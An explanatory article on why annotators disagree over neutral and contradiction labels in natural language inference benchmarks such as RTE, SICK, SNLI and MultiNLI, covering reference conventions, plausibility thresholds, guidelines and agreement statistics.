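# Neutral or contradiction: annotator disagreement over labels in natural language inference benchmarks

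## What the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction leave open

Natural language inference (NLI) is a task in computational linguistics in which a person or a program reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The three answers are usually labeled *entailment*, *contradiction* and *neutral*. Earlier researchers called the task recognizing textual entailment and wrote "unknown" for neutral. Researchers use NLI mainly to test how well a program represents the meaning of sentences.

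Three pairs from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) show how the labels work. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented the corpus, which contains about 570,000 English pairs. "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport." "An older and younger man smiling" is neutral towards "Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor", because the men may be smiling at something else. "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" contradicts "A man is driving down a lonely road", and all five people who labelled that pair agreed.

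A benchmark scores a program against one correct answer for each pair, the *gold label*. Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for each pair in the part of SNLI that they checked, one from the person who wrote the hypothesis and four from other workers. A label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label. About 2% of pairs had no such majority; these are marked with a dash, and the standard evaluation skips them. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used the same procedure for MultiNLI, a corpus drawn from ten genres of speech and writing. A program that answers "neutral" therefore loses the same credit whether contradiction received all five votes or only three.

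The two sentences in the race car pair contradict each other only if the reader takes both to describe one scene. Otherwise both can be true, since a race car can start up in front of a crowd while a man drives down a lonely road somewhere else. The usual definitions do not tell the reader to assume a single scene. Williams and colleagues define a contradiction as a hypothesis that is "necessarily false or inappropriate whenever the premise is true", an entailment as one that is necessarily true or appropriate, and a neutral hypothesis as one that is neither. This wording does not specify which man or road the hypothesis is about, or how much weaker "inappropriate" is than "necessarily false".

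Anyone who labels a sentence pair needs an *answering rule*, a stated or unstated convention for choosing one of the three labels. The rule has to settle whether the two sentences describe the same situation and how unlikely a hypothesis must be before it counts as false.

### One boat or two

Bowman and colleagues illustrate the problem of reference with the premise "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". If both sentences describe the same sinking, the pair is a contradiction, because one boat cannot sink in two oceans. If they may describe different sinkings, the pair is neutral, because the premise does not rule out another boat sinking in the Atlantic.

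The contradiction reading relies on the *same-situation rule*, which the literature also calls reference determinacy. Under this convention, the premise and hypothesis describe the same entities and the same event. The neutral reading relies on the *open-reference rule*, which allows the sentences to describe different entities or events unless the text establishes that they are the same.

Entailment labels also depend on whether annotators assume that both sentences refer to the same thing. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" if "the city" is New York, but the pair is neutral if "the city" could be somewhere else.

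Bowman and colleagues point out that the same-situation rule, applied without exception, would make a report that Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined the US Supreme Court contradict someone's remark that they ate a sandwich for lunch, since no single event is both an appointment and a lunch. Hardly anyone would accept that label. Bowman and colleagues also argue that the open-reference rule would allow too few contradictions, leaving only those between sentences that make broad universal claims, such as (to invent one) "No boat has ever sunk". This slightly overstates the problem, because a proper name can link two sentences without any convention. "Yahoo was founded in 1994" and "Yahoo was founded in 1995" conflict as long as both refer to the same company. But the argument holds for most everyday sentences about a man, a dog or a boat, which have no such link.

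SNLI got round the difficulty by having workers write each hypothesis as another caption for the photograph that the premise described.

### How unlikely is false

Annotators can agree on what a premise and hypothesis refer to and still choose different labels. In a made-up pair, the premise is "A man in a suit walks through an office" and the hypothesis is "The man is unemployed", and both are taken to describe the same man at the same moment. He probably works there or somewhere like it, but he could be on his way to a job interview. A reader who thinks a contradiction must be impossible will call the pair neutral, while a reader who asks only what the premise would lead a sensible person to believe may well call it a contradiction. The two readers agree on who the man is and how likely he is to be unemployed, but they differ on the *plausibility threshold*, which is how unlikely a hypothesis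 must be, given the premise, to count as a contradiction rather than neutral.

Both choices fit into one scheme. Write *P* for the premise, *H* for the hypothesis and *s* for the situation that *P* describes. The reference rule determines which probability *p* the reader assesses:

- Same-situation rule: *p* is the probability that *H* is true of *s*, given that *P* is true of *s*.
- Open-reference rule: *p* is the probability that *H* is true of whatever entities and events it picks out, given that *P* is true of *s*. These may lie outside *s* unless the wording ties them to it.

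The pair is then labeled a contradiction if *p* ≤ *c*, an entailment if *p* ≥ *e*, and neutral in between, where *c* is the plausibility threshold and *e* is the corresponding threshold for entailment. Strict logic sets *c* = 0 and *e* = 1. Annotators do not compute probabilities, and the scheme is only a way to distinguish the two choices.

For the office pair, suppose that 1% of suited men seen walking through an office are unemployed, and that more than 2% of men in general are. The threshold could be a strict zero or a looser 2%.

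| Pair | Reference rule | Strict threshold (*c* = 0) | Looser threshold (*c* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat, Pacific / Atlantic | Same-situation | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Boat, Pacific / Atlantic | Open-reference | Neutral | Neutral |
| Suit in office / unemployed | Same-situation | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Suit in office / unemployed | Open-reference | Neutral | Neutral |

The label for the boat pair depends only on the reference rule. The office pair is a contradiction only if the reader both assumes that the sentences describe the same man and accepts a looser threshold. A neutral label on the office pair is therefore compatible with three of the four combinations, so one can infer very little from it about how the annotator read the pair.

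### Where the three labels came from

The three-way task grew out of the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of contests for language programs that began in 2005. In the early rounds, programs answered only yes or no. The organizers' call for the second round, *The Second PASCAL RTE Challenge* on Corpora-List, defined entailment by what a typical reader would infer to be "most likely true", given ordinary knowledge of language and the world. The organizers never required logical certainty, so *e*, as defined above, was below 1 from the start.

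A "no" in this format could mean either that the text contradicted the hypothesis or that it did not settle whether the hypothesis was true. In 2007 Christopher Manning, Dan Moldovan and Ellen Voorhees separated the two cases in an optional pilot in the third challenge. The Stanford NLP Group, which hosted the pilot's web page, said the aim was to push systems towards "more precise informational distinctions".

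*Contradictions and Justifications* (Voorhees, 2008) describes the pilot, which reused the 800 pairs of the main task. The answer key had 410 entailments, 72 contradictions and 318 unknowns. Assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) were to mark a contradiction if a person would most likely conclude that the text and hypothesis could not both be true.

Two assessors independently judged every pair and agreed on 83%, but they agreed less often about contradictions. Of the 120 pairs that at least one assessor called a contradiction, both chose that label for 66, or 55%. The other assessor chose unknown for 43 pairs and entailment for 11. Some of these disagreements were probably mistakes, since the counts were made before adjudication. Voorhees nevertheless held that two people can disagree on such pairs without either being mistaken, and she called the single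 correct answer a simplifying assumption that is "not actually true". Scoring the contest's twelve submitted runs against the raw labels of the first set of judges, instead of the official key, changed their ranking, including which run came first.

She was also wary of tightening the annotation rules. This would raise agreement, but she thought tighter rules were worth having only if they captured something about entailment that systems ought to embody. As an alternative, she suggested marking every disputed pair as unknown, reasoning that the dispute itself is strong evidence against the other two labels. That policy is reasonable for a contest, but for the boat pair it would mean adopting the open-reference rule whenever a single annotator did.

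In *Finding Contradictions in Text* (2008), Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Anna Rafferty and Christopher Manning of the Stanford group studied contradiction as a research problem of its own. They began with the logical definition, under which two sentences contradict each other if no possible world makes both true. They then replaced it with a looser definition that they thought closer to human intuition, under which two sentences contradict each other when they are extremely unlikely to be true at the same time. This differs slightly from the test that Voorhees described. Few readers would conclude that the man in the office *could not* be unemployed, but some would find it extremely unlikely. Two annotators who each faithfully applied one of these wordings could therefore label the pair differently.

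For the same project, the group relabelled the data from the first three challenges with the three-way scheme. Contradictions made up about 10% of the pairs, according to the Stanford NLP Group's *Stanford Contradiction Corpora*. De Marneffe alone labelled some of those sets, while students and faculty labelled others in duplicate and then resolved their disagreements.

De Marneffe and Manning's annotation guidelines stayed in use longer than the relabelled data. NIST, by then a co-organizer of the contest, acknowledged in *RTE-4 Guidelines for Participants* (2008) that it had based its own rules for contradiction on them. It took from them the rule that annotators should treat people mentioned in both texts as the same people "in the absence of clear countervailing evidence". For example, if the text describes a woman who stabbed her partner because she did not want to watch a football match,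 and the hypothesis describes a woman who passionately wanted to watch the championship, annotators should assume that both describe the same woman and label the pair a contradiction.

It was harder to decide whether two texts described the same event. NIST's default was to assume that overlapping descriptions did. It treated a ferry collision that killed 28 people and a ferry sinking that killed 100 or more as one disaster, so the pair was a contradiction. It treated a suicide bombing at a police station in Mosul and a car bombing outside a police station south of Baghdad as two attacks, so that pair was unknown. A year later, NIST's *RTE-5 Main Task Guidelines* (2009) put the rule in stronger terms. Entities and events in the two texts were "always supposed to be the same" unless there was "major context" to the contrary. A report of 30 dead in a train accident near London thus contradicted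 a report of 27 dead in a train accident. Annotators could still assume two events when the descriptions were very different.

It is hard to say how these rules apply to the boat pair. A difference in place can make two passages contradictory. In NIST's example, two people met in Greece according to one passage and in Italy according to the other, and NIST called for a contradiction if other details pointed to a single meeting. But the difference can also suggest that there were two events, as it plausibly did with the bombings. The boat sentences contain no other details to settle which it is. The default favours contradiction, but an annotator who took the two oceans as evidence of two sinkings would not obviously be breaking the rule.

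The threshold was just as informal. According to NIST, "very probable" was enough for entailment, so buying a book entails paying for it, but criticizing a proposal does not entail rejecting it. In an example of contradiction, Fidel Castro sends a letter to the UN Secretary-General in the text and visits the UN in the hypothesis. Annotators were to ignore tense and treat the two actions as simultaneous, and since it is "highly unlikely" that a man visits the UN while writing to it, the answer was contradiction. The pair would be unknown if the actions could happen at different times, or if contradiction required impossibility.

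By the fourth challenge, the three-way decision was part of the main contest. The organizers built a test set of 1,000 pairs, of which 50% were entailments, 35% unknown and 15% contradictions. Three annotators judged each pair, and Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues (2008) report in *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* that the organizers discarded every pair on which the annotators disagreed. Some of those disagreements were about whether a hypothesis contradicted the text or went beyond it. Discarding these pairs made the test cleaner but removed the evidence that the line between contradiction and unknown was unclear.

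### Counting the votes

SNLI and MultiNLI include the individual votes as well as the gold label, which together describe a pair in more detail than the gold label alone. The *label distribution* is the share of annotators who chose each label. If three of five annotators choose entailment, two choose neutral and none chooses contradiction, the distribution is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

*Entropy* condenses the distribution into one number for how evenly the votes are spread. With *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ as the three shares,

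*entropy* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + *p*₃ log₂ *p*₃),

where a share of zero contributes nothing. For the 3-2-0 vote this is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.971 bits. Full agreement gives 0 bits and a three-way tie gives about 1.585, which five votes can never reach. One SNLI pair has "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" as its premise and "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella" as its hypothesis. It drew three votes for neutral and one for each of the other labels, or 1.371 bits. Its gold label is simply neutral.

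Entropy ignores which labels the annotators chose, so a 3-2-0 vote and a 0-2-3 vote both have an entropy of 0.971 bits, although only the second is a dispute between neutral and contradiction. Entropy also does not show why annotators differed. If three of five annotators read the boat pair by the same-situation rule and two by the open-reference rule, the vote is 0-2-3 and nobody has made a mistake. This is *human label variation*, disagreement in which more than one label is defensible. Two careless clicks would produce the same vote through *annotation error*, meaning labels that prove invalid when someone checks the reasons behind them.

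Annotators can also disagree for reasons other than the two open parameters. Jiang and de Marneffe, in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), discuss a MultiNLI pair with a 0-2-3 vote, whose premise is "What changed?" and whose hypothesis is "Nothing changed." The question assumes that something changed, which supports contradiction. But a question asserts nothing, which supports neutral.

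Five votes are also a small sample. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would call a pair a contradiction and 40% would call it neutral. Five annotators drawn at random would then return a majority for neutral about 32% of the time, and the benchmark would record neutral as the correct answer. If opinion were evenly divided between the two labels, either would be equally likely to become the gold label. Researchers later collected one hundred labels each for some of these pairs.

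## The SICK corpus: labels collected without a rule about shared reference

The workers who labelled SICK, the first large corpus to use the three-way labels, had no rule about shared reference, whereas NIST's assessors had a loose one. Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014) presented the corpus in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*. Its name stands for Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge. It has almost 10,000 English sentence pairs and was meant for testing programs that build the meaning of a sentence from numerical representations of its words.

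Marelli and colleagues took picture captions about everyday activities and simplified them by removing names, modal verbs and references to time, and by turning every caption into a complete sentence. They then derived three new sentences from each simplified caption by rule, for example by making an active sentence passive or adding a negation, and paired the caption with each of them. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. The researchers collected labels in both directions, from the first sentence to the second and back, but no worker judged the same pair both ways.

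The workers saw one short example of each label and no strict definitions. Nobody told them that the sentences came from pictures, which would have given them a reason to imagine a single scene. They had only the two sentences, each often beginning with "a man" or "a woman", and in ordinary English a second "a man" usually introduces a different man.

*Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* (Kalouli, Buis and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the result with "A woman is carrying a bag" and "A woman is not carrying a bag", a pair whose final label was neutral. (A slide in *NLI Data and Annotations* (Kalouli, 2020) shows the longer version, in which the woman is Asian and in a crowd, and the bag is black.) The sentences plainly contradict each other if they describe the same woman, but under the open-reference rule they may describe two different women, as with the boats.

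### Contradictions in one direction only

If sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B must also contradict A, because the two cannot both be true. Entailment doesn't have to hold in both directions, since sprinting entails running but running does not entail sprinting. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva searched SICK for pairs whose contradiction labels held in only one direction, and reported in *Correcting Contradictions* (2017) that they had found 611, about 6% of the corpus. In 327 of these pairs, the first sentence was labelled as contradicting the second, but the second was labelled as neutral towards the first. In 276 the labels were the other way round, and the remaining 8 were labelled as entailment in one direction and contradiction in the other.

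This could happen without any worker being illogical, because different workers judged the two directions. If workers were split 60 to 40 between contradiction and neutral in both directions, the majority labels would differ about 43% of the time. The search would miss the other 57% of such pairs because their labels would match, so the 603 pairs split between neutral and contradiction are probably only some of those on which workers were divided.

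Labels can also be asymmetric if annotators treat an improbable hypothesis as a contradiction. Suppose A is true in 10% of situations, B in 2%, and both together in 0.1%. Given A, the probability of B is 1%; given B, the probability of A is 5%. An annotator who labels anything below 2% a contradiction would do so only when A is the premise. This could account for some of the 603, though the examples in the paper look much more like disputes about reference.

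Kalouli and colleagues attributed some of the pairs to ungrammatical or nonsensical sentences and others to error. "The blond girl is dancing behind the sound equipment" should contradict "The blond girl is dancing in front of the sound equipment" in both directions, since "the" refers to one girl. They could only guess that some workers had imagined two observers standing in different places. After setting such cases aside, they attributed the remaining 520 pairs to the indefinite articles and the lack of any guideline on referents. In one of these pairs, the first sentence describes a fearful little boy on a climbing wall and the second describes a fearful little boy on the ground.

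They considered applying the open-reference rule throughout, but this would have made nearly all of these pairs neutral, and most pairs in the corpus were already neutral. They also considered changing "a" to "the", but that would have produced a different corpus. They settled on what they called a "hard compromise", assuming that both sentences referred to the same entities and event, whatever the articles, if two conditions were met. Each sentence had to describe a single action or state, and the two had to be close enough in meaning. Under this rule, a sentence about a man getting off a car contradicts one about a man getting into a car. "A man is eating a banana" and "The man is not eating a banana by a tree" were too far apart, because only the second mentions a tree. (That pair would be neutral even if both sentences were about the same man, since he could be eating his banana on a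 bench.) They admitted that closeness was hard to define and "might vary from annotator to annotator".

They argued that the same-situation rule produced a more useful corpus. That is a fair reason to choose the rule, but it is not evidence that the workers who thought of two little boys misread the sentences.

### What a stated rule did

The 2019 study tested whether clearer instructions would help. Twelve graduate students in computer science and linguistics at the University of Colorado Boulder labelled 224 randomly chosen SICK pairs in both directions, with three students to each direction, and explained each label in writing. The instructions told them to imagine the first sentence as the caption of a picture and to treat it as everything they knew about the world of that picture. If one sentence described a man in red pants walking and the other a man in red pants running, they were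 to assume that both referred to the same man and the same event. They were also to ignore differences between "a" and "the", and to treat descriptions of a stick as huge and as small as contradictory, even if a child and an adult might disagree about its size.

The students agreed 73.25% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kalouli's slides list a kappa of 0.68 beside the 73.2%, but that kappa comes from a practice set of 24 pairs that all twelve students labelled first. Agreement on the practice set was 75.8% overall, with 93% for entailment, 80% for contradiction and 63% for neutral.

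The students' labels differed from SICK's in 17% of cases. This difference cannot be attributed entirely to the rule about reference, because the students also had more training than the crowdworkers, far fewer pairs to label, and no financial incentive to work quickly.

The rule seems to have worked on pairs like the one about the bag. Agreement was around 90% when either sentence contained a negation, and most of the negations were of this simple kind. It was 71% when neither did. It is impossible to say how much of an improvement this was, because SICK's published labels record only the majority and not how the original workers voted. Agreement was 62% on pairs whose people or events were hard to treat as the same, compared with 77% on the others. Kalouli and colleagues decided which pairs were hard after reading the students' reasons, so the comparison is not fully independent.

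The annotators' written reasons show where the instructions fell short. One student labeled "Two sumo ringers are fighting" and "A man is riding a water toy in the water" a contradiction because "the subjects and activities are completely different". Kalouli and colleagues thought this plainly wrong, since the first sentence gives no basis for judging the second. But one could defend the student's label on the grounds that, if a caption covers everything known about a picture, a picture of two wrestlers is not a picture of a man on a water toy. The instructions explained how to label sentences about two men in red pants, but not sentences about entirely different people. The researchers concluded that future guidelines should state explicitly that a contradiction requires shared reference.

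Another pair had a girl "getting a tattoo removed from her hand" in one sentence and "getting a tattoo on her hand" in the other. Two students chose contradiction and the third chose neutral, because she "could be getting both at the same time". All three seem to have had the same girl in mind, so they differed on the plausibility threshold, which the rule about reference does not affect.

The rule also could not settle what words mean. In one practice pair, the first sentence described a white dog standing on a grassy hill, and the second described a dog standing on the side of a mountain. Three students labeled the pair entailment, four contradiction and five neutral. With the sentences reversed, two chose contradiction and ten neutral. So the students, too, chose contradiction more often in one direction than in the other, even with the rule in front of them.

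### Three teams and three sets of guidelines

Kalouli, Real and colleagues later compared instructions directly in *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*. They gave the same 100 pairs, 50 from SICK and 50 from SNLI, to three teams of three graduate students. The first team used SNLI's wording, which asks whether the hypothesis is definitely true, definitely false or possibly true as a description of the premise. The second used the 2019 guidelines. The third got only a brief explanation of the three labels.

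The researchers had chosen half of the pairs as clear-cut and half as controversial, meaning that they expected trouble with reference, with vague words or with the direction of the inference. Agreement within each team was as follows:

| Guidelines | Clear-cut pairs | Controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI wording | 72.1% | 51.9% |
| 2019 guidelines | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| None | 50.8% | 38.9% |

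Having guidelines added at least 21 points on the clear-cut pairs and 13 on the controversial ones. The team without guidelines also found the task easiest, rating its difficulty 1.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.14 for the team given SNLI's wording and 1.95 for the team given the 2019 guidelines. Presumably they felt surer of their answers because nobody had mentioned the alternatives.

The explicit rule about reference raised agreement much less. Agreement was 4.6 points higher than with SNLI's wording on the clear-cut pairs and 0.6 points higher on the controversial ones, where the rule should have helped most. Three people labelling 50 pairs make 150 two-person comparisons, so 0.6 points is about one comparison. When the students' own difficulty ratings decided which pairs counted as controversial, agreement on those pairs was 35.3% with the 2019 guidelines and 20.6% with SNLI's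 wording. These two percentages are based on different sets of pairs, because each team had its own hard pairs, 14 for one and 20 for the other.

With three people to a team, a single unusual reader affects two of every three comparisons, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the guidelines from the effect of who was in each team. Kalouli and colleagues acknowledged that it was small and inconclusive. The gap between having some guidelines and having none is large enough to take fairly seriously, unlike the gap between the two sets of guidelines. Agreement is also an incomplete measure of what a rule does, because two teams could have the same level of internal agreement while one called the boat pair neutral and the other called it a contradiction, and the published percentages would not show this.

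Kalouli and colleagues also took the third team's poor agreement as an argument against letting people annotate as naturally as possible, which Christopher Manning had recommended in 2006. I am not sure that follows, since a defender of Manning could reply that people's natural readings may differ.

### Correcting the labels

The same group had meanwhile been correcting other parts of SICK. They checked 1,513 one-way entailments by hand, but *WordNet for “Easy” Textual Inferences* reports that they could not check the whole corpus this way in a reasonable time. They turned to pairs that differed by a single word, using WordNet, a database of word meanings, to pick out labels that needed checking. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *MonaLog*, counted 409 changed labels among the 3,016 pairs covered by the two efforts. Of these, 198 went from entailment to neutral and 190 from neutral to contradiction.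 In one pair relabeled as a contradiction, a truck goes quickly down a hill in one sentence and up a hill in the other.

Two members of Hu's team then judged the 409 pairs and agreed with the corrected label on only 246, or 60%. The selection favored difficult pairs, but 60% is still a poor rate for specialists checking other specialists' corrections. The choice of labels also affected programs' scores. MonaLog, Hu's logic-based program, rose from 77.2% accuracy on the original test labels to 81.7% on his team's corrected ones, while BERT, a neural language model, fell from 86.7% to 85.0%. Hu and colleagues had tuned MonaLog to the corrected version, so some of its gain was to be expected.

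The two groups later relabeled the entire corpus together. In *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022) kept an original label when enough of five logic-based programs agreed with it, and relabeled the remaining 3,138 pairs by hand over two years. They allowed each pair two labels, one by strict logic, as a judge might see it, and one by the common sense of a "person on the street".

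Under the logic labels, 699 neutral pairs became contradictions and only 34 contradictions became neutral. SICK had far more neutral pairs to begin with, but the rate of change was also higher for them, at about 12% of the original neutrals compared with 2% of the original contradictions. Adopting the same-situation rule would produce this pattern, but careless clicking would not obviously do so. In all, 1,176 of 9,927 pairs changed (nearly 12%), counting 112 that the team set aside as ungrammatical or absurd. The paper's text, however, gives around 9%.

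The common-sense labels gave almost the same result, with 713 neutral pairs becoming contradictions. The looser standard mostly affected entailment. In the team's practice set, pairs with two different labels were usually neutral by logic and entailments by common sense. This suggests that reference matters more than the plausibility threshold for SICK's neutral and contradictory labels, because the looser standard should have yielded many more contradictions than the strict one if the threshold were the main source of trouble. The evidence is limited, though, because the team's initial guidelines already allowed a contradiction when two events were merely "highly unlikely" to happen together, so their strict standard was not very strict.

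After discussing 345 practice pairs and writing guidelines on 15 kinds of problem, these researchers still reached a kappa of only 0.635 on the logic labels they assigned by hand. The twelve students reached about the same kappa, though on an easier selection of pairs.

Their final guidelines still needed a rule for when two sentences were close enough to describe the same situation. "A woman is walking" contradicts "A man is walking" because the walking can be the same event. "The man is walking" and "The dog is eating" are neutral because nothing links them. SNLI, which is also built on captions, treats such unrelated pairs as contradictions.

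## SNLI and MultiNLI: a rule set by the writing instructions

SNLI treats unrelated captions as contradictions because of what Bowman and colleagues asked their workers to write. They took nearly all their premises from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs on the sharing site Flickr. Crowdworkers had written these captions for an earlier project, and they tend to describe literally what is in the picture. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, Bowman and colleagues showed each worker a caption and asked for three more:

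- one that is definitely a true description of the photo (entailment);
- one that might be a true description of the photo (neutral);
- one that is definitely a false description of the photo (contradiction).

About 2,500 people took part. Bowman (2016), in *Modeling Natural Language Semantics in Learned Representations*, puts the average pay at about 16 cents a task.

Bowman and colleagues withheld the photograph from the workers so that the text alone would be enough to recover each label. They gave the workers an example of each kind of caption for "Two dogs are running through a field." The definitely false example was "The pets are sitting on a couch", and they explained that the dogs cannot be both running and sitting.

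That explanation works only if the pets are the two dogs and both captions describe the same moment. The instructions don't state this rule, but they hardly needed to, because a worker who accepts that both captions belong to one photograph already accepts that they describe one scene at one time. Referring to a photograph was a way to get 2,500 untrained people to follow the same-situation rule without explaining it to them.

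### What the checkers were told

The writer's label records only what the writer was trying to produce. Bowman and colleagues therefore had four other workers check each of nearly 57,000 pairs, including all 20,000 in the development and test sets. The remaining 513,000 or so training pairs have only the writer's label.

Bowman reproduces the instructions for this second round, and they come closer to a definition. A second caption is definitely correct if it would fit any photo that the first one fits, and definitely incorrect if it would fit none of them. Write *F*(*P*) for the set of photos that the premise fits and *F*(*H*) for the set that the hypothesis fits:

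- Entailment: every photo in *F*(*P*) is also in *F*(*H*).
- Contradiction: no photo is in both sets.
- Neutral: some photos in *F*(*P*) are in *F*(*H*) and some are not.

In the scheme of thresholds, the situation *s* is the photo, and taken literally the wording sets *c* = 0 and *e* = 1.

The example of a contradiction does not meet this definition. It pairs "A kitten with spots is playing with yarn" with "A puppy is playing with yarn". Both captions could fit a photo of a kitten and a puppy fighting over the same ball, so the pair is neutral under a literal reading of the instructions. To label it a contradiction, a worker must also assume that both captions describe the same animal, or that the photo contains only one animal worth mentioning. Bowman and colleagues make much the same assumption in a footnote. They write that a worker who reads that a dog is lying in the grass can safely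 assume it is the most prominent thing in the photo and very likely the only dog. They consider the problem of reference greatly reduced but not completely solved.

Marelli and colleagues had met this difficulty with SICK. In a passage that Bowman quotes, they report that their workers saw no contradiction between a woman wearing an Egyptian headdress and a woman wearing an Indian one, since a single scene could contain two women. They suggested that pictures might encourage people to treat the two as one. SNLI takes roughly this approach, using the idea of a photo to establish that the scene is the same. But a photo can also show two women, so annotators must still decide for themselves whether both sentences describe the same woman.

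### What became of the sandwich

Bowman and colleagues argued that a corpus with one correct label per pair needs one rule about reference throughout. The photograph supplies such a rule. Two of their pairs are good tests of it: one about the tourist in New York, and one about the Supreme Court appointment and the sandwich.

The tourist example is easy to resolve if both sentences describe the same photograph. Any photo of a tourist visiting New York is also a photo of a tourist visiting a city, and "the city" in its caption would naturally mean the one pictured, so no one has to decide separately what "the city" refers to.

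The sandwich pair is still a contradiction when its sentences are treated as photo captions. In the slides for a talk about the corpus, *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues rewrote the pair as two captions, one of Ruth Bader Ginsburg being appointed to the court and one of a man eating a sandwich for lunch. They marked the result "Different photo", which counts as a contradiction. They had called that label unintuitive for two ordinary sentences, but they intended it for captions. It seems more natural there because the question is now whether the second caption describes the photo, and most people would agree that a caption about a lunch is a false description of a photo of an appointment.

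Such pairs did get into the corpus. In a random sample of 100 test pairs, Bowman found three whose hypotheses arguably had nothing to do with their premises, all labeled contradiction. In one, a man plays the saxophone in the street, and the hypothesis is "A woman is flying crosscountry." The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. But only a third of SNLI's pairs are contradictions, so an overall share of 3% would mean that about one contradiction in eleven was of this kind. The slides contain a less extreme case, in which a man sells donuts at an exhibition and a woman drinks coffee in a small cafe.

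Bowman summarizes the task by saying that workers produced a contradiction by describing "a similar but different scene". This is nearly the reverse of the NIST guidelines for the RTE contests. NIST's assessors took very different descriptions as evidence of two separate events, as with the two bombings in Iraq, and therefore as a reason to answer unknown. In SNLI the same evidence is a reason to answer contradiction, because a caption for another scene is a false caption for this one.

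### How often the annotators agreed

All five labels matched on 58.3% of the pairs that Bowman and colleagues checked. According to their slides, the writer's label received three or four of the five votes on another 32.9%, and a majority chose a different label on 6.8%. No label had a majority on the remaining 2.0%.

Bowman and colleagues also measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Agreement was highest for contradiction, the label most affected by the question of reference, at 0.77, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. The overall figure was 0.70.

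The low figure for neutral does not mean that neutral pairs were especially obscure. Neutral lies between the other two labels and collects disputes from both sides. The published kappas are enough to estimate how many disputes came from each side, provided that each label received about a third of the votes (the gold labels are split almost evenly). Take two annotators of the same pair at random. If a label has share *p* and kappa *κ*, the chance that exactly one of the two chose it is

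2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *κ*).

This gives 10.2% for contradiction, 12.4% for entailment and 17.8% for neutral. Each mismatch involves two labels, so these figures add up to twice the total rate of disagreement, which is therefore 20.2%. Subtracting the figure for entailment leaves the disputes that did not involve entailment:

| Labels chosen by two annotators of one pair | Estimated share of comparisons |
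|---|---|
| The same label | 79.8% |
| Entailment and neutral | 10.0% |
| Neutral and contradiction | 7.8% |
| Entailment and contradiction | 2.4% |

Disputes between neutral and contradiction account for nearly two in five disagreements in SNLI. Disputes between neutral and entailment are somewhat more common.

Annotators agreed on contradictions more often in SNLI than in the RTE pilot of 2007. When at least one of NIST's two assessors in the pilot called a pair a contradiction, both did so 55% of the time. The corresponding estimate for SNLI is about 73%. Part of the gain probably comes from the photograph and part from how the pairs were made. To produce a contradiction, SNLI's workers had to invent a definitely false caption, so they had good reason to choose a clear case. The 2007 assessors instead had to judge pairs that other people had assembled for a yes-or-no task.

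Bowman and colleagues thought their kappas were, if anything, too low, because the pool of annotators was large and some people labelled much more than others. But other features of the checking would have raised agreement. After catching some workers guessing at random in an early batch, the researchers restricted the job to about 30 trusted people. If those 30 did nearly all of it, they supplied about 7,600 labels each on average, which gave them a lot of practice at answering in the same way. The researchers had also labelled one in every 250 batches themselves. The instructions that Bowman reproduces promised a dollar for every answer in those batches that matched the researchers' label, so workers who wanted the bonus had to think about what the researchers would say.

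### From photographs to situations

Williams and colleagues drew nine of MultiNLI's ten genres from the Open American National Corpus, including telephone calls, government websites, fundraising letters, travel guides and the 9/11 Commission report. The tenth was fiction. They kept SNLI's three requests, but without photos they could not ask for captions. For written non-fiction, they instead told workers that the line they were about to read "will describe a situation or event". Workers then wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about that situation or event, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect.

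The researchers wrote four other versions of the prompt, one each for the spoken genres, fiction, letters and the 9/11 report, whose content they thought might be upsetting. They arrived at the wording by trial and error and by talking to annotators. In total, 387 annotators contributed to the corpus.

MultiNLI's phrase "the situation or event in the line" serves much the same purpose as SNLI's "the photo". It may even be more explicit, since workers had to write *about* that situation. But a situation in a phone call or a government report need not have clear boundaries or be limited to a single moment, as a photograph is. One MultiNLI premise is "Met my first girlfriend that way", with the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later." Three of the four people who checked it chose contradiction and one chose neutral. Both sentences are presumably about the same speaker and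 the same girlfriend, but the label is still open to dispute because the pair doesn't establish what "later" is later than.

Williams and colleagues had expected trouble with reference. They doubted that anyone could write explicit rules about it that an untrained person would easily understand, and they saw no reason to assume that SNLI's approach would carry over to abstract writing. They were surprised to find that it was "not a major issue", and their evidence was that agreement came out almost the same as in SNLI:

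| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All five labels the same | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Individual labels that match the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Individual labels that match the writer's label | 85.8% | 85.2% |
| Gold label same as the writer's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Gold label different from the writer's label | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| No gold label | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Agreement differed little between genres. Individual labels matched the gold label least often for articles from *Slate* magazine (87.1%) and most often for letters and the 9/11 report (90.1%). The rate for government documents, which Williams and colleagues had singled out as abstract, was close to the lowest at 87.4%.

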